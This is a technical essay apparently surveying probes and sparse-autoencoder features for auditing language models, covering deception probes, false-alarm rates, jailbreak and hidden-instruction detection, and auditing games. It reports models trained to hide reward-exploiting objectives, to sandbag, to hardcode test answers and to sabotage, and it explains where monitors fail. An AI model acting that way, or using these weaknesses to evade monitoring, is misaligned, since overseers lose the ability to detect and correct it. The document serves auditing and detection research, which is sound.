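Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the rule for when a model misbehaves is as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. This proof doesn't apply to the experiment, where the rule was just to be hostile about weight. The experiment also doesn't show that every kind of probe would fail. An auditor with labelled examples could train a probe for hostility itself, much as Alfano and colleagues did for cyber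 misuse. The Fanatic is mainly a problem for an auditor who expects a single deception probe to detect harms for which there are no labelled examples.

### Information that the model does not use

A probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, not that the model acts on it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied this difference with an SAE and a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to judge statements deceptively, and ranked the SAE's features in two ways. The first ranking used the alignment of each feature's direction $d_i$ with the probe:

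$$c_i = w \cdot d_i$$

The second ranking used the gradient to estimate how strongly each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated equal numbers of features from different groups. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. Removing 54 shared features changed the answer for 27%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap between the shared and probe-only groups was smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%. Ablation did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed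 the other way.

A probe can detect a behaviour through a reliable correlate, even if it doesn't pick up the cause. The correlate may stop being reliable when conditions change. An auditor who wants to explain why a model lied, or to stop it from lying by editing its activations, also needs an ablation test.

### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of bad cases, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and monitors a million conversations of which one in 10,000 is bad. It will catch 95 of the 100 bad conversations and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of correct flags is

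$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{106}$$

Such a probe could have an AUROC well above 0.95, but for half of its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%. That is roughly a hundredth of the false-alarm rate at which researchers usually report results.

Requiring a second detector to agree can remove many false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag about 90 bad conversations and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags will be correct. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because a legitimate security question can mislead both detectors. Kramár and colleagues found that sending the least certain 8% of cases to a language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

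A behaviour's rarity matters less in an audit before release, because the auditor can choose prompts likely to bring it out and can examine each flag by hand. But Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support a confident claim that a model lacks a hidden goal. They find it more plausible that such detectors could be useful as one tool among several.

### When the audited model changes

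Further training of a model can degrade a probe, so an auditor has to retest the probe after every update. To replace it, the auditor runs the new model on the old labelled examples, fits a new direction, resets the threshold and repeats the tests. Cooney and colleagues did this separately for every model they studied, including each fine-tuned version.

Many of the labels can be reused after a model update. If a transcript shows that a tool returned one result and the model reported another, the report is false whichever model processes the text. This is why Hollinsworth and colleagues built their dataset mainly from such cases. But whether "I have no hidden goal" is a lie depends on which model says it, so an auditor has to establish the facts behind such labels again after each update.

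Refitting a probe can also create the false impression that a model has changed. Jayabahu tried 14 variations of a system prompt on a Llama model without altering its weights. Probes refitted for each variation had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, which might suggest that some prompts made the model hide the truth. A single probe, fitted once, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 variations. After an update, an auditor should therefore run both the old probe and the new one on examples that include the dangerous behaviour.

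A dictionary takes more work to replace than a probe. The auditor has to train a new SAE on the updated model's activations, find new explanations for its features and repeat any causal tests. Comparing the old and new dictionaries is also harder than comparing two linear probes, because a feature may disappear when either the model or the seed changes. Starting the new SAE from the old dictionary would keep more features aligned, but Brzozowski and Chung showed that such agreement may only reflect the shared starting point. To tell the two causes apart, the auditor would need to train a second dictionary on the old model from another seed and measure how many features disappear when the model stays the same.

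## Sparse-autoencoder features against probes on detection tasks

A dictionary takes more work to maintain than a probe, so it needs some advantage to justify its use. For detection, researchers hoped that the advantage would be robustness, but most experiments since 2024 have not supported this. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including one that only tracks a stand-in for the danger, such as the formatting of the harmful examples. A sparse probe can use only a few SAE features. If those features correspond to concepts that the model uses, the sparse probe should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns and should cope better with new kinds of data.

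### Detecting harmful intent

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known test in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs will eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make some useful task easier. The task they chose was detecting prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if it contained a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals) and the model complied.

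The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions from Alpaca, both public collections. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made harmless prompts that look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous request. The out-of-distribution test used other collections, and its jailbreaks and harmless rewordings did not appear in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

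The probes read layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not separate even the training examples. With somewhere between 5 and 20 features, sparse probes became nearly perfect on data like the training set, but their scores fell out of distribution, while the linear probe's hardly changed. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Their results were similar whether they chose features by the difference in average activity or by a regression with an L1 penalty.

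The SAEs might have done worse than the linear probe because of their training data. They came from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, and were trained on general text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. The researchers therefore trained new SAEs on conversations and also tried fine-tuning the existing ones, which takes less compute. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and training from scratch did no better. In some cases the best single fine-tuned feature came close to the linear probe. Resetting some features before fine-tuning made no clear difference, and neither did adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data.

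They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Such a probe can use every active feature, so any drop in performance reflects what the SAE fails to reproduce. The table shows how much worse these probes performed than probes on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on similar test data | Loss out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
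| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar data as on familiar data for the original SAE, and 16 times as large for the fine-tuned one. An auditor who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE preserved almost everything relevant.

The task was a limited test of SAEs because the linear probe was already almost perfect. The experiment could show that an SAE was worse than the probe, but not that it was noticeably better.

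### Adding SAE probes to a set of baselines

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, avoided this problem by collecting 113 yes-or-no tasks, many of them hard. The tasks included telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained probes on the last token of each prompt at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The SAE probes used either 16 or 128 features. Increasing dictionary size from 16,000 to a million features made little difference, but dictionaries with more features active at a time gave better probes.

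If researchers try many SAE probes and report the best test score, some of them will look good by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to five standard classifiers trained on raw activations. The practitioner picks the method with the highest validation AUROC, $V$, and then finds its test AUROC, $T$. If $B$ is the set of standard methods and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the gain is

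$$\Delta = T\Big(\arg\max_{m \in B \cup S} V(m)\Big) - T\Big(\arg\max_{m \in B} V(m)\Big)$$

The gain can be negative, because the method that does best on the validation data may do worse on the test set. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

The researchers had expected this, since an SAE discards some information and a linear probe with plenty of data can work well without one. They thought SAE features would be more useful when a good probe is hard to train, so they made the tasks harder in four ways.

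| Difficulty | How the researchers created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were wrong | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | 8 tasks with new languages, altered names or harder examples | SAE probes often did worse |

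For the last two rows, they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data no longer resembled the test data and was not a fair basis for choosing a method. When data was scarce or unbalanced, the selection step chose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks, so the probes had a real chance to help.

One failure under covariate shift occurred when the task was to detect the phrase "living room" and the test prompts were in French. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. It was active on the English phrase, weaker in all 15 other languages the researchers tried, and not active at all on the French translation. A person reading the feature's explanation, "mentions of living rooms", would not have guessed that it depended on the language.

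### The advantage from pooling

Earlier results had been more encouraging. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described preliminary work at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They took each feature's highest value in the prompt (max-pooling) and trained a classifier on these values. The classifier did about as well as a probe on raw activations, or slightly better, on artificially generated prompts, but a probe on raw activations at the last token did better on prompts from people.

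SAE features had their clearest advantage when Bricken and colleagues translated prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or rewrote them in computer encodings. The feature classifier then had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The SAE was trained on data that was 90% about biology, so an auditor could not expect the same from a general-purpose SAE. The result also contrasts with the "living room" feature, which failed after a single translation. Whether SAE features carry over to other languages seems to depend on which features the SAE happens to contain.

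Kantamneni and colleagues traced part of the apparent advantage of SAE features to a weak baseline. For their pooled baseline, Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled raw activations, taking the maximum of each entry across tokens. Max-pooling makes sense for SAE features because each one is supposed to have its own meaning. A single entry of a raw activation usually has no clear meaning, so taking the maximum of each entry separately mixes numbers from different tokens and loses information.

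SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of a random sample of 60 tasks, and max-pooling raised that share to 19.6%. When Kantamneni and colleagues then gave the standard methods a better way to combine tokens, attention pooling, the share fell to 8.7%, or about five tasks.

During the project, promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once the paper's two lead authors worked harder on the alternatives, although they had wanted SAEs to perform better. In an accompanying post, signed Subhash and Josh, they describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

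SAE features have also had disappointing results when used to change models. Kantamneni and colleagues report that Farrell and colleagues found them less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge of biological weapons. Smith and colleagues cite similarly negative results by Wu and colleagues on steering a model's output.

### Newer tests of attacks and deception

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared linear probes on raw activations with probes on SAE features for detecting prompts that attack a model, such as jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in emails. Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, trained each probe on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out. On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw probe had an AUROC of 0.912 and the SAE probe had 0.838. The raw probe had reached 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It used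 a later layer than the SAE probe, but this probably doesn't explain the gap between them, since a raw probe at the SAE's layer was slightly more accurate than the one at the later layer.

The two probes were more evenly matched than the overall figures suggest. After Fomin merged two small related datasets, 17 remained, and the SAE probe was more accurate than the raw probe on nine of them. Its average accuracy was 4 points lower, but about half of that gap came from a single dataset of hidden instructions, on which it scored 26% and the raw probe 63%.

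On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate than the raw-activation probe (76.2% compared with 68.3%). However, accuracy depends on the threshold, and the raw probe's AUROC was 0.920 at its best layer, so a badly placed threshold may account for some of its errors. Fomin concludes that raw activations tend to do better on Llama, but that this is not a general rule.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports another favourable result, for SAE probes that detect personal information for the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The probes were trained on synthetic data and, by Goodfire's account, generalised to real data "much better than other probes". As an interpretability company, Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the task is realistic.

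SAE features and raw activations worked about equally well for detecting deception. Moustafa and colleagues compared them at layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B, using an SAE with 131,072 features. The middle columns of the table show AUROCs for logistic probes tested on different kinds of lie from those in the training data. For the last two columns, the researchers trained probes on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had just been deceptive.

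| Type of lie | Raw activations, new kind of lie | SAE features, new kind of lie | Raw activations, same kind of lie | SAE features, same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the model's own identity | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

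On three of the four kinds of lie, both probes performed close to chance or worse. The SAE preserved most of the usable information (last two columns), but it did not make deception easier to recognise in a new setting, so an auditor would have gained nothing here by switching from raw activations to SAE features.

### Possible reasons for the losses

Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations for their result and suspect that more than one applies. The simplest is that SAEs discard information. Their probes on reconstructed activations support this, as does an experiment in which Bricken and colleagues also gave their classifier the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Adding the residual closed the gap where SAE features had done worse than raw activations. Surprisingly, a classifier that used only the residual did about as well as the others.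 Bricken and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty, which shrinks active features, leaves part of each one in the residual. But lost information can't be the whole explanation. In the harmful-intent study, probes on the reconstructions lost at most 0.0013 on the training data, yet the best single feature could not separate those examples.

The dictionary may also lack the right directions. For example, suppose a model represents three concepts by the directions of dictionary A from the first section, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in the plane, with at most two concepts active at once. An auditor wants to flag every activation in which concept 1 has a strength above 0.5.

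| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Activation | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | (0.4, 0) | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | (0.1, 0.87) | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | Yes |

The three activations to flag form a triangle, and the harmless one lies inside it. No straight line can separate the harmless activation from the other three, so every linear probe fails. Dictionary A recovers the strength of each concept, so its first feature alone classifies all four activations correctly. Dictionary B, whose directions are at 60, 180 and 300 degrees, reconstructs the same activations exactly, but none of its features can classify all four correctly alone. SAE features can therefore beat a linear probe in principle, if the dictionary has the right directions.

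Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that trained SAEs usually don't help detectors handle new combinations of concepts. They made artificial activations from known concepts and tested detectors on combinations absent from training. A method that solves a separate optimisation problem for each activation was about 97% accurate when given the true concept directions. SAE features had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the same optimisation, while keeping the SAE's dictionary, brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the dictionary is the main problem.

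They also tried an older algorithm that alternates between finding the coefficients and adjusting the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it reached 92% accuracy on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but it fell behind with many more concepts. On eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the algorithm averaged 95.8%, raw activations 95.6% and a TopK SAE 94.6%. These tasks used familiar kinds of data, so they don't show whether better directions would help out of distribution on a real model.

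Another possibility is that the concept is not a simple combination of a few features. "Harmful intent" depends partly on the judgement of whoever labels the data, and a linear probe can add up hundreds of weak clues. If a probe's direction is an equal mix of $m$ features at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity with each of them is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

With 25 features, the similarity is only 0.20. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied whether models represent the difference between a test and ordinary use, and found that no SAE feature in Gemma-3-1B had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with their probe. Most of the features whose activity differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt responded to formatting, such as question-and-answer layout.

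Nayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The match may be poor because the model spreads the concept over many features, or because the probe picked up a mixture of formatting clues. The second explanation would count against the probe, not the dictionary.

### Accidental patterns in the features

SAE features can also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few features offers no protection. Fomin measured this by checking whether a feature's weight in the classifier survived the removal of any one dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all the data and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

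$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma had a retention below 0.5, which Fomin treats as the sign of a shortcut. The Llama share ranges from 14% to 56% with other cutoffs. Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama barely changed the AUROC, because other features compensated.

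Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their explanations were to a task, then removed the least relevant ones. Reducing eight features to one raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 on the "living room" task and by 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change of data, so accidental patterns were not the main reason for the failures.

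Choosing components by their meaning worked better in a study that did not use SAEs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios. Ordinary linear probes had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three other kinds of deception, so the near-perfect transfer in the harmful-intent study is not typical. The researchers then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most. A language model described each of the top 100 components and judged which would carry over to new settings.

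Limiting a probe to the 19 best-rated components raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 for false reports about insider trading, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 for deliberate underperformance. Researchers had hoped to get this kind of benefit from SAE features. Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training set, but their method needs no SAE, and principal components don't depend on a random seed.

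### How much of the loss comes from instability

A random seed can hurt detection if it produces a dictionary without the one feature that a task needs. In the plane example, dictionaries A and B both reconstruct the data exactly, but a single-feature probe is perfect with A and fails with B. A probe on all three of B's features succeeds because their coefficients add up to 0.8 for the harmless activation and at least 1.4 for the others. Instability should therefore matter most for probes that use very few features.

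Barin-Pacela and colleagues let their probes use the whole dictionary, and the TopK SAE's average accuracy was a full percentage point below that of raw activations. The standard error over three seeds was only 0.05 percentage points, so a better seed would not have closed the gap. In Gadgil and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, combining dictionaries did help when the probe used only one feature.

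Other losses would remain even if every training run produced the same dictionary. A "living room" feature that doesn't respond to French would fail on French prompts even if it appeared in every run. Information that every run discards would still be missing, and a concept spread over hundreds of features would still be hard to capture with five of them. Choi and colleagues made their features more repeatable, but sparse probes on those features did slightly worse than sparse probes on ordinary TopK features. An auditor should not expect a more stable dictionary to detect known dangers better.

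### Better SAEs and unlabelled dangers

To check whether these results apply only to early SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction had improved over the same period. The SAE that did better than raw activations in Fomin's tests came from Gemma Scope 2, a more recent collection, but the language model was also different, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the SAE.

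A stronger reply is that the tasks all came with labels, which an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour would not have. The negative results are therefore weaker evidence about search. They are still evidence against using SAEs for detection, because adding SAEs brought no average gain even when Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to a few examples.

### Finding faults in the data

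SAE features were more useful for checking the datasets. In an early version of their experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless set included questions, whereas the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

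This cleaning also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same patterns and done worse out of distribution. The published comparison therefore understates what the SAE contributed. An auditor could use features this way even without an SAE for the audited model, because the faults are in the data and an SAE on another model can reveal them.

Bricken and colleagues similarly found that one of their features responded to instructions about academic formatting, which happened to be more common in harmless prompts. They showed that adding such text to harmful prompts misled both the feature classifier and the one trained on raw activations, a shared weakness that the feature had exposed.

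Features can also help identify wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that responded to ungrammatical text in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences where the feature and the label differed were in fact ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression, probably because the SAE was not trained on the wrong labels.

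Simpler methods could find many of the same faults. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences in CoLA. In a dataset of human and AI writing, an SAE feature for punctuation showed that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. Kantamneni and colleagues found the same pattern by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and checking where it responded most strongly. But Subhash and Josh say that the work was considerably easier with SAE features, for which public tools and explanations already exist. They also expect the probe method to miss a pattern that is only the second or third most important in a dataset, whereas an SAE lists each pattern as a separate feature.

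## Searching for hidden behaviour that nobody has labelled

A list of separate patterns is most useful to an auditor who does not yet know what to look for. Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on this point. They argue that in a search, a feature only has to give people an idea, which they can then check without the SAE.

### Why an unstable feature can still supply a hypothesis

One of their main examples is a study by Movva and colleagues of which news headlines attract readers. With the check that Peng and colleagues recommend as a last step, the method runs as follows:

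1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the headlines, which are lists of numbers that represent each text.
2. Select the features that best predict how much engagement a headline received.
3. Have a language model put each feature into words, for instance "protests or actions of dissent".
4. Label headlines directly for that concept and test whether the labels predict engagement.

The test in step 4 uses only the headlines and the new labels, so its result does not depend on whether another seed would have produced the same feature. The headlines should be new, because a feature chosen from thousands can fit the original data by chance. If the feature was meaningless or missed half of the protest headlines, the auditor has wasted some effort but has not made a false claim. A detector built on the same feature, however, would repeat its errors on every text it screened.

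The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses on headlines and similar data than prompting a language model or topic modelling did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

Steps 1 and 2 still depend on the dictionary, however. If it has no feature for a concept, nobody will think of labelling that concept, so finding nothing in one dictionary is weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose an auditor gives a model a probability $h$ of having a hidden behaviour. The dictionary contains a relevant feature with probability $p$, and the auditor who sees that feature realises what it means with probability $q$. If the auditor never reports a behaviour that isn't there, the probability that one exists after an empty search is

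$$\frac{h(1 - pq)}{1 - hpq}$$

With $h$ at 10% and both $p$ and $q$ at 50%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of hidden behaviour only to 7.7%. Using three independent dictionaries would raise $p$ to 87.5% and lower that probability to 5.9%. Even with a dictionary that always contained the feature, it would fall only to 5.3%, because the auditor would still overlook the feature half the time.

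Step 4 also works only for concepts that a reader can see in the text. People can label whether a response flatters the user, but not whether the model believed it was being tested. Evidence for such a belief still has to come from activations, so the auditor needs causal tests and has more reason to care whether the feature recurs.

### The auditing game

Researchers use auditing games to test search on models that conceal their behaviour. One team plants a problem in a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

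The model had learned to seek high scores from reward models, which rate a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. They left a few flaws out of this later training to test whether the model had learned a general objective or only a set of habits.

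Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. It is hard to tell from four games how much each method contributed, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers therefore had AI agents replay the game. A single agent won 13% of the time. When they ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42%.

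Interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were both key to winning the game. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too favourable.

The SAE in the human game was trained on data that included the synthetic documents, an advantage most auditors would lack. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B and used a public SAE that had not been trained on the documents. Their model also exploited the five flaws they had held back.

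Two behavioural tests failed on the new model. One asks the model to write the user's next message, and the other asks it to continue a description of an assistant that behaves strangely. In the original game, these tests revealed something about reward models in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. In the replication, the rates fell almost to zero once the model learned to conceal its objective.

One SAE feature was a clue to the hidden objective. It was among the 20 most active at the token that introduces the assistant's answer, and it was also active where the model exploited a flaw, for example by adding needless decimals, recommending films or urging users to vote. It was active on the synthetic documents too. In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. Its usual explanation would not have suggested a hidden objective,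 and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team that did not yet know about the objective.

Hindsight was also a problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which auditors could not reliably identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. SAEs looked promising, but the auditors tried them only after learning which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the auditors would have won the game with SAEs.

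### How SAEs ranked on AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many planted behaviours. They trained each of 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Half of the models were trained on conversations that displayed the behaviour and half on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it. Before any further training, the document-trained models disclosed the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%. The researchers then trained every model to conceal its behaviour, either by imitating evasive answers or by a method that also penalised disclosure.

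The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target model and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each tool was tested in 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
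|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the opening words of an answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

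The three best tools were black-box, meaning they used only the model's text. SAEs helped little on any type of model. Honesty steering ranked below them and did harm. Two other white-box tools ranked above them: activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and steering with a direction derived from confessions. Each of these two beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

The SAE tool was limited to 50 general prompts, which the agent could not choose. It ran the target model on them and listed the most active features at each token, after a language model had filtered out syntax and incoherent clusters. These prompts might never have activated features relevant to a behaviour that depends on the user's identity. One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and no white-box tool helped to find it.

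SAEs did help the agent audit one document-trained model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose features for AI governance led it to ask about policy. But it identified the scepticism in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the target model. On document-trained models that had learned to imitate evasive answers, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models whose training had penalised confessions, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined this penalty with training on conversations, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

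Even the best tool would not justify much confidence in a search that finds nothing. If the tool succeeds 58% of the time, an empty search would lower an auditor's probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. Allowing ten guesses per run is also generous, and since every AuditBench model had a planted behaviour, the scores don't show how often an agent would flag a harmless model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on that. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones, but the saboteurs had not learned to conceal the sabotage.

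### Why good evidence does not always help the agent

Some tools produced relevant evidence without improving the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They also tested the tools without the agent, partly by asking a language model whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. That model already knew what the behaviour was, whereas an auditor has to work out what it might be from the same output.

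One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE results included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not check whether the model hardcoded its answers.

Agents also neglected useful tools, never using raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted them. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, which agents then investigated. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation.

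These are failures to recognise or pursue evidence, so they lower $q$ in the formula above, not $p$. A more stable dictionary would not correct them. AuditBench can't show how much a better dictionary would help, because its SAE tool relied on a single public SAE. Its results don't distinguish misses where that SAE lacked a feature for the behaviour from misses where the agent failed to understand a feature that was there.

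### From a feature to a finding

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) put a feature through most of the checks that an audit would need. They studied an ordinary error in GPT-2 rather than a hidden goal, but the steps are the same. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", but it failed on 61 of 300 such prompts.

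Of the 24,576 features in a public SAE, the one that best separated failures from successes had an activity averaging 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on the rest. Its published explanation was "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys".

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first interpretation was that the word "keys" activates a cryptography concept that interferes with choosing the name. If so, prompts with "the keys" should also fail more often in new samples, and removing the feature should restore the model's accuracy.

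The model failed on 93.3% of the original prompts with "the keys" and on 7.5% of the others. Across five random samples of prompts, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3%, as predicted. But with the same SAE, this feature was the strongest predictor of failure in only one of the five samples. Many features had nearly equal scores, so small changes in the prompts changed which one ranked first. An auditor can therefore get a different top feature without retraining the SAE.

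Ablating the feature in all 45 prompts with "the keys" reduced the number of correct answers from three to two, so the second prediction failed. This doesn't fully rule out the cryptography concept as a cause, because other features that predicted failure almost as well may carry the same information. The next step would be to remove those features together and compare the effect with that of removing random features.

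The best behavioural test changes only one thing in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Would this change your answer?* to study an error by Gemma 3 27B, which misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min". Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the error from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. For GPT-2, an auditor could replace "the keys" with "the book" in the failed prompts, then try "the house keys". If the cryptographic sense of "keys" causes the failures, adding "house" should reduce them.

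An auditor could then report the GPT-2 results as follows:

| Statement | Evidence | Can the auditor report it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 usually fails when the object is "the keys" | 42 of 45 prompts failed, compared with 19 of 255 others, and the pattern held in new samples | Yes |
| The feature is active on these prompts | Active on 42 of 61 failures and 3 of 239 successes | Yes, for this dictionary |
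| The feature causes the failures | Removing it did not help | No |
| GPT-2 confuses the object with cryptography | Only the feature's explanation | Only as a hypothesis |

The statement about "the keys" would hold even if no other SAE learned this feature, because the researchers used the feature to notice the pattern but established it with the prompts.

Other features have passed causal tests. OpenAI researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. They first selected the features whose activity the harmful training changed most (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, 2025). In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they narrowed these to ten. Adding the direction of one of these features to GPT-4o's activations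 made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it in misaligned models made them behave better.

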